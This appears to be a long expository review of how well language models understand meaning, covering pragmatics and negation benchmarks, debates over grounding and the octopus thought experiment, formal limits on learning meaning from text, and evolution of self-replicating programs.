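Someone who says "The kitchen is a bit warm" may want a window open. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested whether models understand such hints, using multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The hardest English part has 60 questions based on dialogue from the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. Each involves choosing the right punchline, the meaning of an ironic remark, or what a speaker implies by breaking a rule of conversation, such as by giving an irrelevant answer. Ten native speakers answered the same questions. Cao and colleagues turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning.

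| | Humour | Irony | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7% | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash, a Google model, did better than the native speakers on all three tests. The comparison is small, with only ten people and 60 questions. The correct punchlines are also the original lines from the scripts, which models may have seen in training. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make them harder to recognize, but kept the wording of the dialogue. Memorization is less likely to explain the results on the other two tests, because they wrote those answer options themselves.

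The models' wrong answers also differed from people's. For irony, 54% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 45% of people's. Literal readings made up a smaller share of the models' errors when they were asked to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering, but a slightly larger share when they were asked for general step-by-step reasoning. Neither prompt helped Gemini. Extra training can also improve an open model considerably. *PragReST* (2026) reports a score of 85.8% for a tuned 14-billion-parameter model on an older test of implied meaning, compared with 86.4% for people.

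Some models still have trouble with conditional sentences. A parent who says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten dollars" normally implies that you won't get the money otherwise, although the sentence doesn't literally say so. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested mostly captured the literal meaning of conditionals but often missed what people would infer from the context.

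### Negation

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" If a model got the first one right, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. When the answers changed, about 95% of the new ones were of the right kind, such as another city.

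The questions are strange, which makes these very poor results hard to interpret. A person might assume that "What is not the capital of India?" contains a mistake and answer "New Delhi" to be helpful. A wrong answer could therefore come from misreading the question or from guessing what the questioner wanted, and separating the two would require people's answers to the same questions. By the time the study came out, each model's developer had a stronger one, so the results may not apply to the best systems.

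The internal workings of open models give clearer evidence of a real weakness. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, while certain neurons promote a favoured alternative, such as Paris. One head's attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Models were also more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident about. So the negation has an effect, but it is sometimes too small to change the output.

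Training with stronger corrections for confident answers raised the rate of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions of the kind used in training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on other kinds. General performance hardly changed. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that open models that give wrong answers contain components that process negation correctly. Attention in the late layers favoured simple shortcuts, and removing it greatly improved accuracy. Many of these errors therefore arise after the model has processed the "not" correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when a negative prefix replaces "not", even though the meaning is the same.

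### Ambiguous requests

When a request has two reasonable readings, a careful assistant should ask which one the user meant, or at least mention the choice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognize an ambiguous question but rarely asked for clarification. The stronger models were about 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. Most of the models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o mini.

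*Ambig-DS* (2026) tried to distinguish models that miss an ambiguity from models that notice it but don't mention it. The study gave models data-analysis tasks with a missing detail and checked both their working and their final answers. When it was unclear which quantity to predict, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly acknowledged the problem in its working 64% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano never did. When the goal of the analysis was unclear, every model acknowledged this less than 10% of the time, and none pointed it out in the final answer in a way that would let the user correct it.

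When Gemini detects a problem but doesn't mention it, it is failing to communicate, and more training in asking questions might fix that. The other results are harder to interpret, because a model may represent an ambiguity without mentioning it. All three models are small and cheap, so their scores are weak evidence about larger ones.

### Long passages and rare constructions

In a novel, "she" on page 200 may refer to someone last named on page 198. Tests of reference mostly use much shorter texts. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) notes that widely used collections consist mainly of documents under 1,000 tokens, because marking every reference in a long text is slow and expensive. Even a long document may not test long-range reference, since in one collection annotators linked expressions only within a window of 13 sentences. High scores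 on these collections are therefore weak evidence that a model can keep track of the characters in a novel. The shared task has begun to add longer texts to address this.

Rare constructions are easier to test because a single sentence is enough. *CxMP* (2026) used pairs of sentences to test whether models understand who does what in nine English constructions. Small models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters made few correct judgements, and recent open models with about 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some constructions. Scivetti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which very large models showed a fairly nuanced understanding of a range of constructions, but those studies mostly relied on prompting. A prompted model also has to understand the question, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that it misunderstood the construction.

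## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A model that answers "Ben" when asked who has Anna's bike understands the sentence in the working sense. Many philosophers and linguists require more, because a program that has processed only text has never encountered a bike. The dispute is partly about the facts and partly about the word "meaning", which people use in several senses.

### Four senses of "meaning"

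Suppose Anna calls from the next room, "The dog is at the door." Her words "the dog" stand for a particular animal, and this connection between words and things is called reference. "Dog" also has a conceptual role, which is its place among other concepts, such as animal, barking and puppy. The sentence's conventional meaning, that a certain dog is at a certain door, stays the same whoever says it. Speaker meaning is what Anna intends to get across, probably that somebody should let the dog in. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces the contrast between these last two kinds of meaning to the tradition of the British philosopher Paul Grice.

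A person can have one of these without another. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because others in their community can tell the trees apart. Conceptual roles also vary between speakers more than they suspect. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns like "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that everyone else shared their meaning.

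Text is clearly a good source of conceptual roles, since even simple word vectors capture many of them. The dispute is mainly about reference and speaker meaning, which involve things outside the text.

### The octopus test

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not only to the people using it. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and concluded that at least some symbols must be connected to perception.

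In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. They define understanding as working out *i* from *e*. A corpus contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a language model trained on it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can answer "Cool idea,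 great job!", as the real recipient often did. But it could not build the catapult or pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Later, a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail here, because giving a useful answer requires connecting words with real things.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice to such questions. This counts against the prediction about behaviour, although the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a modern corpus includes a lot about bears. The improvement doesn't affect the point about coconuts, since a model could give good advice about them without being able to recognize one.

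The argument's weak step is concluding that, because a corpus contains no pairs of expressions and intentions, it contains too little information about them. For example, Anna says "The dog is at the door" far more often when a dog is at the door. What people write depends on the world and on what they want, so their text carries some information about both, though a thought experiment can't establish how much.

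### Reference without perception

One reply is that meaning may not require reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this view to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argued in 2022 that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, but a reader can learn from text how these concepts relate to others.

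Learning meaning from the relations between words works less well for words about things people can perceive. Someone might know from reading that most people write with their right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left, and still not know which side is which. Those sentences would be the same if the whole world were mirrored. Relations between words apparently can't teach someone which side is left, though a single gesture could.

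Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) accept that reference matters but argue that a speaker can inherit it. Most people who talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano never met him, but they refer to him because they learned his name through a chain of uses that goes back to people who did. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes their argument as implying that a model's own uses of "Peano" may refer to him too, because its training text consists of words with a history of such uses. The octopus could then talk about coconuts without being able to recognize one, much as Putnam's speaker talks about elms.

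But a photocopier can reproduce the name "Peano" without referring to him, so a causal link to earlier uses is not enough. The argument also needs an account of what counts as using a word. Rhee similarly objects that the history of a name doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas when the context calls for one of them.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out that people use "grounding" for five different things: connections between words and their referents, between words and perception or movement, between one word and another, between speakers in a conversation, and between words and stored knowledge. They think that reference requires the first kind of connection, and that a system can have it without a body. According to Rhee, they require that the system's internal states carry information about the world, and that a process of selection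 has given those states the function of carrying it. The mercury in a thermometer meets both conditions, because its height depends on the temperature and the thermometer's makers chose it for that reason.

Suppose that a model has an internal state that varies with the location of a city. The state probably carries information about the city, since what people write about a city depends on where it is. Training also kept the state because it improved predictions. It is less clear whether the state's function is to carry information about the city or only about texts that mention the city. Next-token prediction rewards a common falsehood as readily as a truth, which suggests that the function concerns only the texts. Preference training rewards true answers to the extent that people recognize them, which gives a better reason to think that the function concerns the city itself.

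About half of the researchers who answered a 2022 survey of the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### What assertions reveal about a language

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program outputs. They doubted that it could learn what the programs do. Critics objected that programmers often write tests into their code, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", where the assertion stops the program if the two sides differ. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so the text contains evidence of what "x = 3" does. English has similar assertions, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

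Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out when such evidence is sufficient. As a very generous substitute for unlimited text, they let the learner query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and it always receives the right answer. The learner must use these answers to compute a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal in that context.

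The learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it is allowed. Arithmetic is an example. The learner puts all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent "2+6", it queries each string in turn until it finds one with the same value, which will be "8", and uses the position of "8" on the list as the representation. "4+4" gets the same number, so the second program only has to compare the two numbers. The search always ends, because the learner reaches the expression itself if it finds no earlier match.

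Merrill and colleagues then constructed languages without this property, in which the task is impossible. Each program in these languages contains a number *n* and defines a function, "leq()", that reports whether *n* is less than a hidden constant *M*. The value of "leq()" depends on *n*, much as the reference of "her" depends on the rest of a sentence. The learner can check whether "leq()" equals "True" when *n* is 1, 2 and so on. If *M* is infinite, the answer is always yes. A learner that stops after *n* = 1,000 would have received the same answers and produced the same representation if *M* were 1,001, so the second program must be wrong about one of the two languages when *n* is 1,001 or more. The same happens wherever the learner stops. Gold's proof about learning from correct sentences relies on the same kind of uncertainty.

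This result depends on strict conditions. The learner has to represent "leq()" before knowing which *n* will accompany it. If it knew *n* first, a single question would be enough. A trained language model can't ask further questions either, but it computes a vector for each word from the preceding context. It also only needs to be right about contexts that people produce. If programs rarely mention numbers above 1,000, a model that is wrong about them loses very little accuracy. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about English, but they expect its complexity to make the problem harder.

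### How much a single utterance leaves open

Another formal result concerns speaker meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, treat communication as a matter of three random quantities: the meaning *M* that a speaker intends, the utterance *U*, and the context *C*, which speaker and listener share. A listener who has only the utterance is left with an uncertainty of H(*M*|*U*) bits about the meaning, which splits into two parts:

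H(*M*|*U*) = H(*M*|*U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C*|*U*).

The first part, H(*M*|*U*, *C*), is the uncertainty that remains even in context, and the second, I(*M*; *C*|*U*), is the information that the context would add. Suppose someone says "Let's meet at the bank", and speakers who say this mean a business half the time and a riverside the other half. The utterance alone leaves one bit of uncertainty. If both people are carrying fishing rods whenever the speaker means the river, and never otherwise, the context removes all of that uncertainty, so H(*M*|*U*, *C*) is zero and I(*M*; *C*|*U*) is one bit.

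Cheng and Cotterell use this quantity to limit how often any method can recover the intended meaning from the utterance. If there are *K* possible meanings and the method is right with probability *p*, then

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(*M*|*U*) − H<sub>2</sub>(*p*)] / log<sub>2</sub>(*K* − 1),

where H<sub>2</sub>(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). The formula follows from an older result called Fano's inequality. After the listener guesses, someone could clear up any remaining doubt by first saying whether the guess was right, which conveys H<sub>2</sub>(*p*) bits on average. If it was wrong, they would then say which of the other *K* − 1 meanings was correct, which takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(*K* − 1) bits. Together these must cover the uncertainty the listener had.

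If an utterance has nine possible meanings and leaves one bit of uncertainty about which is intended, no method can be right more than about 86% of the time. When a guess is wrong, identifying the correct meaning among the other eight takes up to log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. At an error rate of 13.9%, this adds up to 0.139 × 3 bits to the 0.58 bits of uncertainty about whether the guess is right, for a total of 1.00 bits. A method can reach 86% only if one meaning has that probability and the other eight share the rest equally. If the one bit comes from two equally likely meanings, as with the bank, the best guess is right only half the time. More training text doesn't help in either case, because the missing information isn't in the utterance.

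To check the formula, Cheng and Cotterell invented languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen signals. Ten of the signals each had a single meaning, and the other five each had a different meaning in every context. Small networks that received only the signal did better when the unambiguous signals were more common, but they always stayed below the ceiling.

They then turned to Mandarin, in which a speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" and leave out the "you". They collected 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, each with one intended pronoun, which the speaker left out in 20.3% of cases. They trained small classifiers to identify that pronoun from the internal vectors of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A simple rule, which picked the stated pronoun and guessed "I" when there was none, was right 85% of the time. The models did not do considerably better,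 and all stayed below the calculated ceiling of about 94%.

That ceiling seems to be based only on which of the 12 pronouns, if any, is present. The models processed the whole sentence, so in principle they could have exceeded the ceiling. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about subtitles, in which the other words apparently rarely reveal a missing pronoun, at least to models of this size.

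The last test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured chips so that a listener can pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener had chosen correctly, and tried to recover the chip's colour from the description alone. On a scale where each of three colour dimensions runs from 0 to 1, they estimated that no method could come within 0.2 of the true colour more than 70% of the time, and none of the models did. If the other two chips are green and blue, "red" is enough to identify the chip but leaves its exact shade unknown.

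In this theory, the context *C* includes everything apart from the current utterance, including the earlier conversation, which a language model in use does receive. If the previous message was "Bring your fishing rod", the model has the information it needs to interpret "bank". Cheng and Cotterell leave limits for such enriched contexts to future work. The ceiling also applies to people. A fluent English speaker who overheard only "Let's meet at the bank" could only guess which meaning was intended, but that wouldn't mean she didn't know English. The theorem limits what anyone can recover from the form of an isolated utterance, but it doesn't show that a text-trained model has learned nothing about meaning. If the nine meanings in the example were equally likely beforehand, the utterance removed 2.17 of the listener's 3.17 bits of uncertainty.

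### Colours, cities and board positions

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should study what models represent instead of relying on thought experiments. Several studies have looked inside text-trained models for structures that match the world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors for colour words are arranged much like the colours in human perception. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that simple probes could recover the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical events, from the internal vectors of Llama-2. Simple word vectors already contain a rough map of the US states, so it isn't surprising that a large model contains more detailed maps.

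Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested in 2022 whether a model could connect such a structure with something new. They gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired words like "left" and "north" with small grids written out as text. GPT-3 could then use direction words that were not in the examples. It could still do this when they rotated the whole grid, which keeps the directions in the same relation to one another, but not when they assigned the words to directions at random. The examples therefore helped by showing GPT-3 how a structure it had already learned fitted the grid, just as one gesture would show which side is left.

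The best evidence that a model uses such a structure comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Using probes, they could still read the whole board position from the model's internal vectors. When they changed the vectors to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. However, their probes were complex enough that they might have computed the position themselves instead of reading it from the vectors. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

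A list of moves determines the position completely, whereas ordinary text leaves out most facts about the world. Models trained on less complete data can learn a much less orderly picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but valid but unusual detours made their performance collapse. The street map implied by the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In a later study, models trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths well without learning a law of gravity that carried over to new problems.

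Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the world the data cover. In Vafa's tests, an Othello model trained on random games represented the board coherently, while one trained on championship games did not, presumably because good players avoid most positions. People likewise write about the parts of the world that interest them. A model trained on their text may therefore represent the well-described parts accurately and the rest only in inconsistent fragments.

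### Matching words with pictures

If text captures relations between things, those relations may be enough to work out which things the words stand for. Suppose a language model places "cat" near "dog" and far from "car", and a vision model, trained separately, sorts photographs of cats, dogs and cars into three unlabelled groups. If two groups are close together and the third is far away, the third probably contains the cars. Adding tigers would help tell the cats from the dogs, since cats are more like tigers than dogs are.

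*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews attempts to match words with images. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched language models with vision models without any examples of words paired with pictures. On a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, their method assigned 51.1% of the pictures to the right word, compared with 10% for guessing. A few known pairs also help a great deal. Another study tested matching two new words with two new images using their similarities to concepts already learned. Accuracy was about 80% with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning concepts in roughly the order that children do worked better than learning them in random orders.

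These results count against Bender and Koller's claim about the coconut. An octopus that had learned the statistics of the messages well enough could come to the surface, look around for a while and work out what some of the words referred to without anyone pointing. It would need to see the objects, and at present it would be wrong about half the time even with ten categories. But it could not do better than chance unless the messages already carried information about reference.

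Some researchers think that text and image models are converging on a fundamental structure of reality, an idea they call the Platonic representation hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp reject this conclusion. The similarity between the models might come partly from the algorithms, or from people on Earth having produced both the texts and the photographs. The second explanation would not be a drawback for understanding English, since English words divide up the world in ways that suit people on Earth.

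### What text conveys badly

Text conveys some parts of a concept much better than others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's knowledge of words with that of language models. Models trained on language alone resembled people on matters such as emotion, but they had "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge" of how things look, sound or feel and how people move when they use them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared models with people using the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large collections of people's ratings of words. The models agreed strongly with people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, and less strongly on those that do.

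The difference extends to abstract words. When psychologists ask people to list properties of abstract nouns, the answers include many sensations, feelings and social situations. Concepts of emotions depend especially on sensations inside the body. People's understanding of abstract words therefore depends more on experience than the argument from "justice" and "quark" assumes. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments of this kind with 21 language models and found a large and consistent difference from people. The study also found internal features related to such experience in Google's Gemma models, so those models have at least some of this information.

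People blind from birth are a useful comparison because they learn much of what they know about appearance from language. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge of what animals look like agrees with that of sighted people in most respects but differs on colour. This is compatible with the finding that text-trained models arrange colour words much as people perceive colours, because knowing that orange lies between red and yellow is different from knowing the colour of a particular animal. Writers may not mention an animal's colour because their readers already know it.

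Blind people understand English, including a good deal about the word "red", so missing one sense doesn't rule out understanding. But they also have touch, hearing, a body and relationships with other people. A text-only model has none of these, so the comparison supports the claim that language can make up for one missing sense, but not that it can make up for the lack of all of these.

### Training on images as well

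Many current models train on images together with text, so Bender and Koller's central premise doesn't hold for them. A photograph captioned "a coconut on a beach" pairs an expression with something outside language, and it also shows details that writers leave out. In principle, a model can learn from such pairs to pick out the coconut directly, without comparing two whole systems of similarities.

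In practice, the improvement is uneven. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models trained on images and text had trouble with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and a 2026 study that found many such problems remained. Xie and Alanwar note that these models often answer questions about a picture without using it. In their own experiments, they gave six models an image and a text that disagreed. Ideally, a model would rely more on whichever source was more reliable. The models shifted in this direction, but only by 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text.

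Xie and Alanwar found an even clearer case in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. When only the instruction indicated which task to do, the model completed the right task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout had always indicated the task during training, it never completed the instructed task. The layout had been enough to identify the task, so the model had not learned to use the instructions there. Training a model on words and images together therefore does not guarantee that it will connect them.

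Acting on the world gives a model another kind of connection to it. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets evidence about what "delete" means that doesn't depend on what people have written about deleting. That evidence still mostly reaches the model as text, such as an error message, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on it. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting changes how models represent word meanings.

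## Why English cannot arise in programs that only copy themselves

A language model trained only on text is exposed to bikes only through what people write about them. A self-replicator, a program that copies itself when run, may be exposed to neither bikes nor writing about them. Researchers have evolved such programs since the 1950s and have found that what the programs can do depends on what helps them get copied.

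### How copying starts in random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with a "soup" of 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs are in a tiny language called BFF, which has ten commands. Four of them move two heads along the program, two copy a byte from one head to the other, two add or subtract one, and two mark the ends of a loop. All other byte values only store data. In each epoch, the computer does the following:

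1. It picks programs at random in pairs and joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string for up to 8,192 steps, during which the commands can overwrite any part of it, including themselves.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

Random mutations also change a few bytes. Nothing scores the programs, so there is no fitness function.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this by compressing the soup, which suddenly becomes much more compressible when most of it consists of copies. In one typical replicator, a short loop copies a byte, then moves the reading head one place right and the writing head one place left. This writes the program backwards into its neighbour, but the copy still works because the program is a palindrome.

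Few of these replicators were present from the start. A replicator took over within 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers added one handwritten replicator. Replicators also took over in about half of the runs that had no mutations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, revised part of this account in *BFF* (July 2026). The original method could detect a replicator only after it had spread. In the new study, they tested single programs directly by joining each one to random bytes, running it through five rounds of copying and checking how much survived. They then calculated the average number of programs they had to test to find one replicator.

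| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that the soup produces | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 counted as a command | 94,000 |

Well-chosen random bytes therefore produce replicators faster than the soup does. Programs still have to interact for a replicator to spread, but interaction isn't an especially good way to find one. In the last row, people also added information to the search. Knierim and colleagues knew that a replicator has to copy to a position 64 bytes away, and they knew how useful the commands are. This knowledge made the search about 300 times shorter than with uniform bytes, a saving of about 8 bits.

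### Parasites, logic and polynomials

Replicators continue to evolve after they appear. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray released a replicator he had written into Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and running time. Some of its descendants lost their copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were shorter, so they were quicker to copy.

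Avida, a similar system, also rewards computation. Programs that fetch numbers from their surroundings and perform certain logical functions on them, such as AND or NOT, get more running time and so leave more copies. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze started evolution from 58 replicators they had found among random sequences of 15 instructions. Each evolved at least one of the nine rewarded functions in at least one of ten trials.

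The idea of such rewards is almost as old as the field. In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe experiments by the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli, who began evolving patterns of numbers in 1953. When two patterns competed for the same place in memory, he had them play a game called TacTix, and the winner reproduced. Over time the patterns got better at the game.

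In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided about half a million random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and assigned each group a polynomial, such as a quadratic function. A program passed the test if it computed its group's polynomial correctly for three random inputs. Programs that passed were certain to interact with another program in that epoch, while those that failed had a 30% chance. Passing the test didn't copy the program, so a successful lineage also had to evolve its own way to copy itself.

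The programs evolved to both copy themselves and solve polynomials. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread they displaced programs that could solve the tasks. Shorter replicators then took over, which left bytes free for arithmetic. Without some exchange between groups, no group solved anything beyond a first-order polynomial.

Some programs exploited the way the experiment stored its input. The register (a small memory slot) that held the input was always zero when programs interacted, but usually held another number during the test. In a minority of the runs where slow calculations reduced a program's chance of interacting, programs emerged that checked this register and stopped early if it wasn't zero. The difference between the two situations wasn't built into the programs, but it affected how often they were copied.

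### What selection stores

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) argue in *Evolution of Biological Complexity* that a sequence contains information only if it corresponds to something else, and that the functional parts of a genome correspond to the environment in which it has to survive. By their measure, the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a complexity of somewhat under a million base pairs in an animal's airways and almost none in most other places, where it can't live.

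They estimate the complexity of a genome with ℓ positions as

*C* = ℓ − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> H(*i*),

where H(*i*) is the entropy of position *i* across a well-adapted population. The unit is one instruction, which in their version of Avida is log<sub>2</sub> 28, or 4.8 bits. If any of the 28 possible instructions works equally well at a position, that position contributes nothing. If only 7 of them work, it contributes 2 bits, and if only one works, it contributes all 4.8. Selection produces this information by removing programs with the wrong instructions. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* compares the process to a population making random measurements of its environment and keeping the useful results.

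Adami and colleagues followed programs of 100 instructions through one major improvement. Over 203 generations, the programs' complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions, a gain of about 27 bits. The researchers also note that simple environments produce simple genomes. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues copied strands of RNA in test tubes where only replication mattered, and the genomes shrank.

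*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that the measure may also reflect influences, such as the pattern of mutations in a particular environment, that may be unrelated to what selection favours. But those influences are also part of the environment, and the environment did not include English in any of these experiments.

We can check whether a fact influenced the programs by asking whether changing it would have changed the outcome. Giving a group a different polynomial in Cicala and colleagues' experiment would have changed which programs passed the test, and therefore how they evolved. But the experiment would have run exactly as it did if English speakers had always called dogs "bread".

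### Zero information about English

We can state the same point precisely with mutual information, the measure used earlier for nouns and verbs. Let *E* be the conventions of English, including which word has which meaning. Let *S* be the starting bytes, the rules and all the random numbers used for pairing and mutation, which together determine a run of the soup. Let *P* be the programs present at the end of the run.

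*E* counts as uncertain because English could have had other conventions, and a program with no evidence can't tell which ones are real. If nothing in *S* depends on English, then I(*E*; *S*) = 0. The information that *S* and *P* together give about English can be split up in two ways:

I(*E*; *S*, *P*) = I(*E*; *S*) + I(*E*; *P*|*S*) = I(*E*; *P*) + I(*E*; *S*|*P*).

*S* completely determines *P*, so once *S* is known, *P* adds nothing and I(*E*; *P*|*S*) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(*E*; *S*|*P*) is at least zero. It follows that

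I(*E*; *P*) ≤ I(*E*; *S*) = 0.

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It holds no matter how long the soup runs or how sophisticated its programs become. Computation can work out what follows from the information a system has, but it can't add information about something independent of the system.

To make the proof more concrete, we can take 1,000 English words with different meanings and shuffle the meanings among them. In one version, "dog" means bread, "bread" means river and "river" means dog. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × ... × 1 versions, or about 2<sup>8529</sup>, and only one of them is English.

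People who spoke this version would write different texts, with sentences such as "The river barked all night", and a language model trained on those texts would end up with different parameters. But a soup started with the same random numbers would end up with the same bytes whichever version people spoke. Suppose one of its programs assigns each of the 1,000 words one of the 1,000 meanings. If every version is equally likely, the program has a one in a thousand chance of getting each word right. On average it gets one word right, the same as blind guessing, and its chance of getting them all right is at most one in 2<sup>8529</sup>.

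It is logically possible for such a program to understand English. A language model's parameters are a long string of bits, and random mutation could in principle produce the same string. "Cannot" here means that the process is no more likely to produce a version that understands English than any other version.

It also leaves open whether the programs could evolve abilities that aren't specific to English. Tracking order or nested structure doesn't depend on what "dog" means, and might help a program copy itself. A program with these abilities would be like a network trained only on brackets, which knows no English but may learn it faster.

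*S* may not be strictly independent of English, since English speakers designed some of these systems. But it is hard to see how their choice of ten commands could reveal what "dog" means.

Sound symbolism makes words slightly less arbitrary. A word like "ding" resembles the sound it names, so a version of English in which "ding" means bread is somewhat less likely than the real one. Even if hints of this kind were strong enough to divide the 1,000 words into two groups of 500 and show which 500 meanings belong to each group, about 2<sup>7535</sup> versions would remain. The hints would therefore supply only about 995 of the 8,529 bits. To use the hint in "ding", a program would also need information about how bells sound, and the programs in the soup have no access to sounds.

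### The luck required

A process with no information about English can produce it only by luck. We can measure this luck in bits, by counting how many times the number of random attempts must double before one is likely to succeed.

LaBar and colleagues generated a billion random Avida sequences at each of three lengths and tested which of them could replicate.

| Length (instructions) | Replicators found | Bits of luck |
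|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 27.3 |
| 15 | 58 | 24.0 |
| 30 | 106 | 23.2 |
| All three pooled | 170 | 24.1 |

A random sequence of 15 instructions has a 1 in 2^70.5 chance of matching one particular sequence. At a billion sequences per second, finding that sequence would take about 50,000 years. Replicators are much easier to find because many different sequences can copy themselves. The chance that a random BFF program is a replicator is 1 in 2^24.8.

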